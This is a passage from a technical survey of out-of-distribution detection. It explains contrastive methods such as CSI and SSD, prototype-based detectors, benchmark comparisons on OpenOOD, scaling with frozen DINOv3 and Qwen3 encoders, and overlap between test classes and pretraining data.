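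The contrastive loss doesn't use class labels, so it pushes apart two different horses in a batch just as it does a horse and a truck. This may help a detector, though it seems wasteful for a classifier. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) illustrates why with two-dimensional points. The first coordinate is enough to separate the two classes, so training only on class labels didn't require the network to keep the second, and its representations detected OOD points with an AUROC of 67%. Adding contrastive training made the representations depend on both coordinates and raised the AUROC to 100%.

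### Rotated copies as negatives

The best-known detector of this kind is CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances" (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020). Researchers had found that adding rotation to SimCLR's alterations could make its representations worse for classification. Tack and colleagues still used rotation, but treated a rotated picture as a different picture rather than as another version of the original.

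In the batch of a horse and a truck, CSI first rotates both pictures by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives eight pictures. It then makes two altered copies of each and applies the SimCLR loss to all 16. Each copy of the upright horse has the other as its only match and 14 negatives, of which eight show the truck and six show the same horse at another angle. A sideways horse is meant to stand in for an OOD input that closely resembles the training data, so that the encoder learns to separate familiar pictures from slightly unfamiliar ones.

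CSI also adds an output layer that predicts the applied rotation, much as in the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues. The total loss is the equally weighted sum of the contrastive and rotation losses.

### Similarity times length

To score an input x, CSI finds the training picture xₘ with the most similar z and multiplies that similarity by the length of the input's own z:

s(x) = maxₘ sim(z(x), z(xₘ)) · ‖z(x)‖

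If a horse has a highest similarity of 0.95 and a length of 20, its score is 0.95 × 20 = 19. An apple with a similarity of 0.85 and a length of 14 scores 0.85 × 14 = 11.9. The difference in length contributes more to the gap between these scores than the difference in similarity.

The full score repeats this calculation for all four rotations of the input, comparing each with training pictures rotated by the same angle, and adds the rotation layer's outputs for the correct angles. It also averages over random alterations of the input, which makes CSI slow. On one-class CIFAR-10, cutting the number of altered copies from 40 to 4 lowered mean AUROC from 94.1% to 92.2%. Shortening the search by replacing the training pictures with cluster centres numbering 1% of the training set lowered it by only about 0.1 points.

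Tack and colleagues found that the lengths of familiar and OOD representations moved apart during training, with the familiar ones becoming longer. It is odd that length carries this information, because cosine similarity ignores it. They suspect that lengthening is an easy way to raise similarity. For example, if the representations of two copies of a picture both have length 5 and are a distance of 2 apart, their cosine similarity is 0.92. If both lengths grow to 10 and the distance stays at 2, the similarity rises to 0.98. Training lengthens the representations of pictures in the training set in this way. Representations of similar pictures also lengthen, while those of OOD pictures lengthen less.

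A geometric argument gives this explanation some further support. Because the loss does not depend on the length of z, the direction that reduces the loss fastest is always at right angles to z, and a step in that direction makes z slightly longer. If z has length 10 and moves by 1, its new length is about 10.05. The argument is incomplete because training adjusts the network's weights rather than z itself, and the explanation remains a conjecture, but the effect is useful. On one-class CIFAR-10, similarity alone gave an AUROC of 90.1%, length alone 92.7%, and their product 93.3%. On ImageNet-30, the 30 ImageNet classes used in the earlier one-class tests, length beat similarity by more, 88.6% to 83.2%. Length is a questionable signal for adversarial inputs, though, because the loss does not limit it and an attacker may be able to inflate it.

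### The effect of rotation on detection

Tack and colleagues tested these choices in the one-class CIFAR-10 setting of Golan and El-Yaniv. Plain SimCLR with the similarity-times-length score reached a mean AUROC of 87.9%. They then added one transformation at a time, training the encoder either to ignore it (a positive) or to treat the transformed picture as a different one (a negative). They also measured how well plain SimCLR could tell transformed pictures from originals.

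| Added transformation | AUROC as a positive | AUROC as a negative | AUROC of plain SimCLR at spotting the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Shuffling parts of the picture | 73.1% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5% | 89.3% | 74.4% |
| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% | 76.0% |
| Cutting out a patch | 84.3% | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| Edge filter | 85.0% | 88.3% | 69.2% |

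Performance fell by 11.4 points when rotated images were used as positives and rose by 6.4 points when they were used as negatives. Using them as positives probably teaches the encoder to discard information about orientation. Training on rotated images with ordinary class labels seems to have had the same effect in the experiments of Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues.

Treating rotated copies as negatives accounts for only part of the gain, because the full method also predicts the angle and uses that prediction in its score. Contrasting rotated copies without predicting the angle gave 91.6%, and predicting the angle without any contrastive loss gave 88.6%, so the two evidently complement each other.

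The last column of the table suggests choosing the transformation that plain SimCLR detects most easily, which requires only in-distribution data. This works for the top two transformations but is only a rough guide for the rest. For example, cutting out a patch was easier to detect than adding noise but helped less.

Rotation barely changed how useful the representations were for classification. Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR and CSI on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to each method's representations, a standard test of their quality. Accuracy was 90.48% with SimCLR and 90.19% with CSI. A developer who chose an encoder by this test would have picked SimCLR and lost several points of AUROC. Features that separate known classes well can therefore differ from features that detect unknown ones well, so it is risky to infer one ability from the other.

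CSI scored 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier result, the transformation predictor of Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues. On ImageNet-30, CSI scored 91.6% and the transformation predictor 85.7%. The score for airplanes, the class on which transformation prediction had done worst, rose to 89.9%. For some pairs of classes, results depended heavily on which class was used for training. A detector trained on dogs recognized cats as anomalies with an AUROC of 90.3%, but one trained on cats reached only 67.0% on dogs. Similarly, training on cars and testing on trucks gave 95.0%, but the reverse gave 72.3%. An average over all classes hides such pairs, which probably matter most in use.

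Rotation hurts CSI's detection when images have no natural upright position. Tack and colleagues trained detectors on texture photographs and used images of textiles as the OOD data. Plain SimCLR could hardly distinguish rotated textures from the originals (50.6% AUROC), but CSI's loss still pushed them apart. AUROC for detecting textiles fell from 70.3% with plain SimCLR to 65.9% with CSI, then rose to 80.1% when Gaussian noise replaced rotation. Steel surfaces and aerial photographs also look much the same at any angle, so testing whether plain SimCLR can distinguish their rotated copies would be useful before training with rotation.

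### Many classes, and test pictures with resizing artefacts

Because a single class is an unusually narrow kind of familiar data, Tack and colleagues also trained CSI on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, still without labels, and compared it with a network that predicts rotations and shifts. In the process, they found a flaw in two popular sets of test images. Earlier researchers had shrunk scenes from the LSUN collection and objects from ImageNet to CIFAR's size with a faulty resizing method that left artificial noise in the images. A detector could score well by reacting to that noise without recognizing anything unfamiliar about the content.

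Tack and colleagues tested how easy this made the task with a score that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and measures how far the total is from the training average. They also built replacement datasets with a correct resizing operation.

| OOD pictures (AUROC) | Pixel differences only | Rotation and shift prediction | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
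| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7% | 92.8% | 97.5% |
| LSUN, correct resizing | 44.1% | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, faulty resizing | 90.5% | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, correct resizing | 52.8% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| House numbers | 85.9% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 82.3% | 89.2% |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 pictures | 66.2% | 68.1% | 79.3% |

Comparing pixels worked better than rotation and shift prediction on the faulty LSUN images, but no better than guessing once the images were resized correctly. The replacement ImageNet set also uses a different selection of classes, so not all of the drop there is due to the artefacts. Still, older AUROC figures on the faulty sets are weak evidence of whether a detector recognizes unfamiliar objects. The artefacts also hid differences between methods. On LSUN, CSI led rotation and shift prediction by 4.7 points with faulty resizing and by 8.7 with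 correct resizing. House numbers remain fairly easy to detect from pixel differences alone, so near-perfect scores on them are also somewhat suspect.

With ImageNet-30 as the familiar data, CSI scored 78.3% on scenery and 97.1% on dog breeds. Rotation and shift prediction scored 53.1% and 77.8%.

### Labels and calibration

Contrastive training can use class labels when they are available. In supervised contrastive learning, each image matches every other image of the same class in the batch. In the version of CSI for labelled data, images match only if they share both a class and a rotation angle. Tack and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the representations and used its MSP as the familiarity score, so any improvement had to come from the training.

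They also measured the expected calibration error, which compares a classifier's confidence with how often it is right. The program sorts predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of those are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

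| Training on CIFAR-10 with labels | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.0% | 6.4% | 85.8% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 93.8% | 5.6% | 88.6% |
| CSI | 94.8% | 4.4% | 90.5% |
| CSI, averaging over four rotations | 96.1% | 3.5% | 92.2% |

CSI improved all three measures, though the last row required four times as much computation per prediction. The gain in calibration is less impressive than it looks. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, as neural networks often are, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence was between 99.2% and 99.6% for all four classifiers. The better-calibrated ones made fewer mistakes, but their average confidence was hardly lower, so a user who wanted lower confidence on hard pictures would have gained little.

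Detection apparently does not require labels. CSI trained without labels and using its own score reached 89.2% on CIFAR-100, higher than the ordinary classifier trained with labels and using MSP.

### Contrastive training for classifiers and simpler scores

Winkens and colleagues, working at the same time, started from the classifier instead. They trained an encoder with the SimCLR loss alone for many passes through the data, then for a shorter time with the sum of the contrastive and classification losses. For detection, they fitted a Gaussian to the representations of each class and scored each input by its fit to the best-matching Gaussian, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% so that training no longer pushes its logit up indefinitely. This tends to make each class form a tighter cluster.

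| Training (AUROC) | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 OOD | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 OOD | CIFAR-10 familiar, house numbers OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 63.9% | 81.1% | 96.7% |
| With label smoothing | 74.1% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| With contrastive training | 72.1% | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

Label smoothing, a trivial change to the training targets, helped about as much as contrastive training did. With label smoothing, contrastive training added 4.2 points on the hardest pair and only 0.3 on house numbers. The comparison with earlier work is also closer than the first row suggests, because the published Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues had already reached 77.5% on the hardest pair. However, Lee and colleagues tuned their method with OOD examples, which Winkens and colleagues did not need.

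The average also hides differences in how much contrastive training helped. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it added about 18 points of AUROC for the pictures that other classifiers most readily confused with CIFAR-10 classes. Leopards, which resemble cats and dogs, had previously scored worse than guessing. Pickup trucks and buses remained a problem, because CIFAR-10 contains automobiles and trucks. One pickup truck scored as more unfamiliar than 49% of ordinary test pictures before contrastive training, but more unfamiliar than only 8% afterwards. This was one of the contrastive detector's worst mistakes, so it is not typical, and it is debatable whether a pickup truck should count as unfamiliar at all.

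*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) showed that the score could be much simpler than CSI's. The method trains an encoder contrastively without labels, then measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training representations. With a single centre for all of CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 99.6% on house numbers and 90.6% on CIFAR-100, about as good as unlabelled CSI, without using rotations or searching for the nearest training picture. But despite these AUROCs, at a threshold that kept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, it let through 50.8% of the near-OOD CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 2.1% of house numbers. An extension, SSD+, uses labels where they exist.

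The scaling in the Mahalanobis distance probably matters here. *Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) found that contrastive representations vary greatly in several directions, which can help or harm detection depending on the score. Plain distance depends mostly on those directions, while Mahalanobis distance also gives weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary.

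### Class prototypes

Later work that uses labels mostly compares images with prototypes, reference points that each represent a class. Training pulls each image's representation towards the prototypes of its own class and away from those of other classes. Each class then occupies a compact region, which suits scores based on distance. CIDER uses one prototype per class, while PALM (2024) uses several because images within a class can differ a lot.

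The number of prototypes can vary by class. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a PALM network trained on CIFAR-100 with six prototypes for each of the 100 classes. They found that 55 of the 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class, as happened with leopards and tigers. Their method, APEX, estimates beforehand how many clusters the pictures of each class form and assigns prototypes accordingly. To score an input, APEX computes its Mahalanobis distance to each class and reduces that distance for classes whose prototypes fit their own pictures well and lie far from other classes.

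Peng and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

| Method | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.6% | 74.6% | 87.2% | 72.3% |
| CSI | 67.5% | 84.8% | not reported | not reported |
| SSD+ | 67.2% | 85.9% | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| CIDER | 47.0% | 87.2% | 77.9% | 77.2% |
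| PALM | 33.4% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 79.8% |
| APEX | 29.3% | 92.9% | 63.3% | 81.0% |

By this comparison, the scores that made CSI and SSD stand out in 2020 and 2021 are no longer competitive. APEX accepted less than half as many far-OOD images as either CSI or SSD+. Progress on near-OOD images has been much slower, and APEX still accepted 63% of them.

It is unclear how much of APEX's advantage comes from matching the number of prototypes to each class. When Peng and colleagues randomly shuffled these numbers among the classes, far-OOD FPR95 before the score adjustment rose from 30.1% to 30.8%, less than the spread of about 1.3 points between training runs. APEX also gets its cluster counts from DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on a far larger image collection, so it draws on outside information that CSI and SSD did not use.

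The resizing problem may also affect the 2026 comparison. Two of its near-OOD sets appear to contain resized ImageNet pictures, with ImageNet-F resized correctly and ImageNet-R incorrectly. APEX accepted 64.9% of ImageNet-F and 26.9% of ImageNet-R. If so, including ImageNet-R makes APEX's near-OOD average look better than it should.

In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021), a study of text classifiers, the supervised contrastive loss generally failed to improve detection. A different contrastive loss, which stops separating texts of different classes once they are a set distance apart, cut the average error rate of the Mahalanobis score at the 95% threshold from 7.3% to 1.7%.

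## Comparisons across many detectors and encoders

Researchers who proposed contrastive detectors mostly chose their own networks, test images and settings, so it is unclear how well their methods would work on other networks. Larger comparisons run many detectors on the same tests, and the most recent ones also vary the training recipe and the encoder. Both affect the results a great deal, and the ranking of detectors on one network poorly predicts their ranking on another.

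### The OpenOOD benchmark

Most of these comparisons use OpenOOD, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in 2022 and Zhang and colleagues extended a year later. The first release covered 35 methods, and the second has results for nearly 40 on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The familiar test data for ImageNet are 45,000 pictures from its validation set. The near-OOD data are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures from 980 classes of the much larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected pictures. The far-OOD data are pictures of plants from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied set called OpenImage-O.

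Selecting out-of-distribution test images by hand is worthwhile. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that the makers of NINCO found some popular test sets in which more than half of the images showed objects from the classifier's own classes. *ICONIC-444* (2026) gives the example of hayfield scenes, which overlap with ImageNet's hay class. A good detector accepts such images as in-distribution, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

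OpenOOD also changed how researchers tune detectors. Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as k in the nearest-neighbour score, and earlier papers often chose them using the test pictures. Zhang and colleagues set aside OOD pictures for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

Even under these rules, Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every dataset. They also ran a stricter test in which pictures of known classes count as familiar even when they are blurry or in an unusual style, and all the detectors performed poorly on it. This is a problem for using detectors to make classifiers more robust, because a detector that rejects every picture of a horse in fog prevents some mistakes but also discards pictures that the classifier would have got right.

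### Accuracy and detection

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested how much a ranking of detectors shifts when only the training changes. They applied 21 detectors to each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The test data were OpenOOD's five test sets plus handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and artificial images. A selection of their results, rounded to whole percentages, shows that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of detection performance.

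| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 89% |
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of one picture) | 78% | 90% |
| MixUp (blends two pictures and their labels) | 78% | 84% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 79% | 80% |
| SimCLRv2, then a classifier on top | 75% | 88% |
| SwAV, then a classifier on top | 75% | 84% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 4/255 | 64% | 80% |
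| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 55% | 71% |

CutMix raised accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered AUROC by about nine. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp and CutMix compress the representations and narrow the range of the largest logits, so that familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. AugMix raised accuracy without this drop in AUROC. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that data augmentation (training on altered pictures) can help detection, but the kind of alteration evidently matters.

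Accuracy and detection were almost uncorrelated over all 56 models, with a rank correlation of 0.04 (1 would mean identical rankings). Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and to worsen slightly above it, with correlations of 0.38 and −0.08. A developer can therefore expect better detection from improving a poorly trained classifier, but not from improving a good one. Even below 76.2%, accuracy may matter less than the correlation suggests, because most of the less accurate models had gone through adversarial training, which also shrinks the gaps between logits.

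The last two rows of the table suggest that the two ways of making a classifier more robust conflict. Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool, but it also weakens the detectors meant to flag unfamiliar images. How much it weakens them depends on the strength of the training. With ε at 0.5/255, average AUROC was still 87%.

The two self-supervised encoders in the table, SimCLRv2 and SwAV, did no better than ordinary training. This is compatible with the results for CSI, which added rotated negatives and a score designed for its own representations, whereas Krumpl and colleagues applied general-purpose detectors to encoders not trained for detection. Their results suggest that self-supervised training alone is not enough to improve detection, at least for a network of this size trained only on ImageNet.

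### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues also split the variation in AUROC by its causes. The type of OOD image accounted for 34%, and the pairing of recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. When they left out the near-OOD sets, where all detectors do poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

SCALE, which rescales the network's activations before computing an energy score, had the best mean rank, 5.15 out of 21, so about four other detectors beat it on a typical model. SCALE and similar methods did very well on the ordinary ResNet-50, where researchers usually develop and test them, but were much less reliable on networks trained with other recipes. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics of features from many layers, had a slightly worse mean rank of 6.54 but was steadier. Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods of this kind,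 including nearest-neighbour distance, for networks trained with strong regularization such as MixUp.

Detectors disagree partly because they respond to different things. For three detectors, Krumpl and colleagues separated the in-distribution images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong.

| Score (AUROC) | Correctly classified vs OOD | Misclassified vs OOD | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
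|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

MSP mainly detects the classifier's mistakes, and it is the only one of the three that does this well. It has trouble separating an unfamiliar picture from a familiar one that is hard for the classifier. GRAM's score barely depends on whether the classifier is right, so it detects unfamiliar pictures about equally well in both cases but is useless for finding ordinary errors. A developer who wants to detect both unfamiliar pictures and ordinary errors probably needs two scores.

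Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found the same division of labour with other networks. They compared 22 scores on four smaller sets of familiar data, using a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer, a newer type of image network, which they fine-tuned. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by measuring distances between datasets with CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions, rather than by eye. They then used a statistical test to look for groups of scores that were indistinguishable from the best one, which is safer than naming a single winner from tiny differences.

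Scores based on class probabilities, such as MSP, were best at finding misclassified pictures on both networks. For OOD pictures, the answer depended on the network:

| OOD group | Convolutional network | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and maximum logit | No clear family |
| Mid | Energy, and scores based on class centres or decision boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far | Scores based on class centres, boundaries or neighbours | Mostly residual-based scores |

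Reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of a representation lies outside the main directions in which the training data vary.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace the difference to neural collapse. When a network learns its training data very well, the representations of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, and the class centres line up with the weights of the output layer. The transformers were far from this state, but the convolutional networks were close to it, so their distances from a class centre or boundary were informative.

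If the shape of the representations determines which detector works, measuring that shape should be enough to choose one, without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used their convolutional networks to train a simple model to do this, then applied it to a different convolutional architecture. The model shortlists about eight of the 22 scores. Its regret is how far the best score on the shortlist falls short of the best score overall. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlist cut regret by 55% on near-OOD data, 75% on mid-OOD and 80% on far-OOD.

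This result is less useful than it sounds because the calculation assumes that the user then picks the best score on the shortlist, which would require OOD pictures. On 47 ImageNet networks, the average regret was 1.05 for the shortlist and 4.64 for the best single score. A random shortlist of eight scores reached 1.25, so most of the improvement on these networks came from having eight scores to choose from. The method also failed on far-OOD data with frozen DINOv2 and CLIP encoders, where its regret was 8.08. Always using Mahalanobis++, a Mahalanobis distance on representations rescaled to length 1, gave a regret of 0.85.

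### Frozen encoders without labels

Mahalanobis++ needs no tuning to a particular recipe, and its success on frozen encoders suggests another approach. A developer can fit a detector to a large encoder that someone else trained on a very broad set of images, without changing the encoder's weights. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is among the works that found simple scores such as nearest-neighbour distance competitive on DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder.

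Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested how this depends on the encoder's size. Their main encoder was DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in small, base and large versions. They compared two very different detectors that don't use class labels.

The first is a Mahalanobis distance with a single centre for all the training data, much like the score of SSD. Suppose the familiar representations vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. The score divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. An input that is 3 away from the centre in both directions therefore gets 9/100 = 0.09 from the first direction and 9/1 = 9 from the second, so almost the whole distance comes from the direction in which familiar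 pictures hardly vary.

The second detector, ReSCOPED, looks at the neighbourhood of an input's representation z rather than at the cloud as a whole. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the familiar representations. From such a network one can read off s(z), the direction and steepness with which the density of familiar representations increases at z. ReSCOPED compares the squared steepness with the curvature of the log density:

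T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z))

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. With d = 100, nearly all points lie about 10 from the centre, which gives T close to 1. A point at distance 15 has T = 2.25, and a point exactly at the centre has T = 0. In this simple case T is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d. The Mahalanobis detector scores the centre as the most familiar point, but ReSCOPED fits a smooth curve to the values of T in the training data and flags any value that is rare there, whether high or low. It would therefore flag the centre, where almost no real points lie. For more complicated distributions, T can also pick up local structure that a single covariance matrix misses.

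Barkley and colleagues used ImageNet-200 as the familiar data and OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets as the test.

| DINOv3 encoder (AUROC) | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | Mahalanobis, mean | ReSCOPED, mean | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| Base | 79.5% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 83.4% | 3.7 |
| Large | 86.5% | 90.8% | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.5 |

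Going from the small to the large encoder added 18 points to the Mahalanobis score. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported 83.3% for MSP on these sets with a classifier trained on ImageNet-200's labels, and 84.8% with outlier exposure. With the Mahalanobis score, the small and base encoders did worse than the MSP baseline, but the large one beat both figures without labels or further training of the encoder.

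The gap between the two detectors also shrank from 9.3 points to 0.5 as the encoder grew. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less once the encoder is good enough. The detectors' ranking reversed twice, so anyone using the small or base version would still have to test both.

The results are even better on smaller images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis score reached 86.4% with the small encoder, 92.3% with the base and 97.0% with the large. CSI and SSD had reached 89.2% and 90.6% without labels, but they learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, while DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images.

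Larger and newer encoders sometimes did worse. On the easy task of telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis score's performance fell from 99.7% to 98.3% as the encoder grew. Among base-sized encoders, DINOv2 separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 better than DINOv3 (95.2% versus 92.3%).

### Language models

Barkley and colleagues repeated the comparison with text. They averaged a language model's internal representations over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text and applied the same two detectors to the averages. One test, CLINC150, consists of requests to a digital assistant, and the OOD requests fit none of the assistant's known purposes. The other test uses film reviews from the SST collection as familiar data and texts from other sources as OOD data. They used three sizes of Qwen3 and the older, much smaller BERT.

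| Language model (AUROC) | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

The two detectors' results again converged at the largest model size. On the assistant requests, the harder test, detection improved with scale, and the largest Qwen3 beat the best fine-tuned BERT, which reached 82.1%. On film reviews, detection with the Mahalanobis score did not improve with scale. Plain BERT beat all three Qwen3 models there, and fine-tuned BERT did best, with 98.1%.

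Such a detector can check a request before the model answers it. A language model processes the whole prompt before it begins to write, so the representation that the detector needs already exists. ReSCOPED adds one pass through a network of about 8 million parameters and one derivative calculation, which took about 5.4 milliseconds for the largest Qwen3 on a single consumer graphics card. If the score is too unusual, the system can refuse the request or hand it to another system. Mahalanobis distance works about as well at this model size and needs no second network, so it would probably be the more sensible choice.

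Barkley and colleagues demonstrate the check on one familiar and one unfamiliar request, using a threshold that 1% of familiar requests exceed, but do not report the check's error rates at that threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve for unfamiliar requests was only about 67%, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of them would probably also reject a fair number of familiar ones. The check also can't predict whether an answer to a familiar request would be correct.

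### Near-OOD errors that remain

Despite these results, a harder set of pictures gives reason to doubt that larger encoders will solve OOD detection. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched ImageNet's validation set for pictures that were mislabeled and show something outside the 1,000 classes. One example is a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, with the label "electric ray". The final set has 655 pictures from 522 classes. More than half show a close relative of a listed class, such as another breed or a species of the same genus.

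They tested a DINOv3 encoder with 7 billion parameters, far larger than any that Barkley and colleagues used. With the best of 21 detectors and a threshold that kept 95% of familiar pictures, it accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones, or about 422 of the 655. An ordinary ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. Every combination of model and detector in the study accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar pictures.

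Each of these pictures once fooled the people who assembled ImageNet, so the set is hard by design and the figures are close to a worst case. SSB-hard and NINCO come from different sources than ImageNet's validation pictures, and a detector can exploit small differences in style. Detectors lose that advantage here because the familiar and unfamiliar pictures come from the same collection. Even with the best detector for each set, EVA02-L, another large network, accepted a share of these pictures 3.8 times as large as the share it accepted of NINCO's.

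Part of the difficulty is that people cannot always agree on whether a picture shows a listed class, and no detector can do well on pictures without an agreed answer. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 doubtful pictures. Trained annotators with access to reverse image search and a language model's description decided that 962 showed a listed class after all, and could not settle on an answer for another 980.

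In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) offer a possible explanation of why detectors miss pictures that resemble a known class. They used a second network to break a transformer's representations into features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. Each ImageNet class had its own set of strong features, with almost no overlap between classes. Pictures from iNaturalist that the classifier labelled "plant pot" activated the plant pot features, but more weakly than pictures of real plant pots did. The detector has to rely on that difference in strength, which is presumably smaller for pictures that resemble the class more closely.

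The claim that the detector stops mattering is also doubtful. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matter*, note that most scores use only the encoder's final representation. They add a signal based on how a picture's representation changes from layer to layer. A small network learns from familiar pictures to predict each layer's representation from the previous one, and large prediction errors count as a sign that a picture is unfamiliar. They added this signal to existing scores on 38 encoders and four benchmarks. It lowered FPR95 for Mahalanobis++ in 131 of 152 cases, by 4.3 points on average.

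The addition also helped with large pretrained encoders, lowering the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score by an average of 13 points on DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP. So two detectors that agree on a strong encoder may both be missing useful information. The gains were least reliable on the hardest ImageNet near-OOD sets, where better detection would be most useful.

### Test classes in the pretraining data

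A broadly trained encoder may also have learned from pictures of the classes that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet, but it is hard to avoid with larger encoders. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, and several of the networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, including EVA02-L, had been trained on ImageNet-21K with its labels. These networks would already have learned many of the SSB-hard classes by name. DINOv3 uses no labels, but its 1.7 billion training pictures very probably include many of the same kinds of object, and Barkley and colleagues do not measure how many.

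This overlap probably makes detection look better than it would be for things that are new to the encoder, as *ICONIC-444* also warns. Small specialised datasets don't solve the problem. They usually have too few images to train an encoder from scratch, so researchers use pretrained ones.

Overlap in the detector's own training data has the opposite effect. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes benchmarks that treat a class as unfamiliar but leave its images in that training data. The detector can then score the class as more familiar than the rest.

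Direct measurements of overlap with pretraining data are rare. *OODBench* (2026) compares a set of unusual photographs from COCO, a public image collection, with the training data of openly available models that handle both images and text. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of such models. We can't assume the same for DINOv3 and SSB-hard, which are a different kind of model and a different test set. The percentage of overlap also doesn't show how many points it adds to AUROC. A more direct test would compare two copies of one network on SSB-hard, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and one not. The 47 networks of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include Swin and ConvNeXt models of both kinds, which could be used for this test.

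How much the overlap matters depends on the inputs the detector will receive in use. If a dog-breed classifier receives photographs of cats and furniture, an encoder already trained on similar images has a real advantage, and the benchmark figures may be a fair guide. The figures are likely to be too optimistic for objects that rarely appear in public image collections, as in many medical and industrial uses.

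## Trials in medical imaging and other specialised uses

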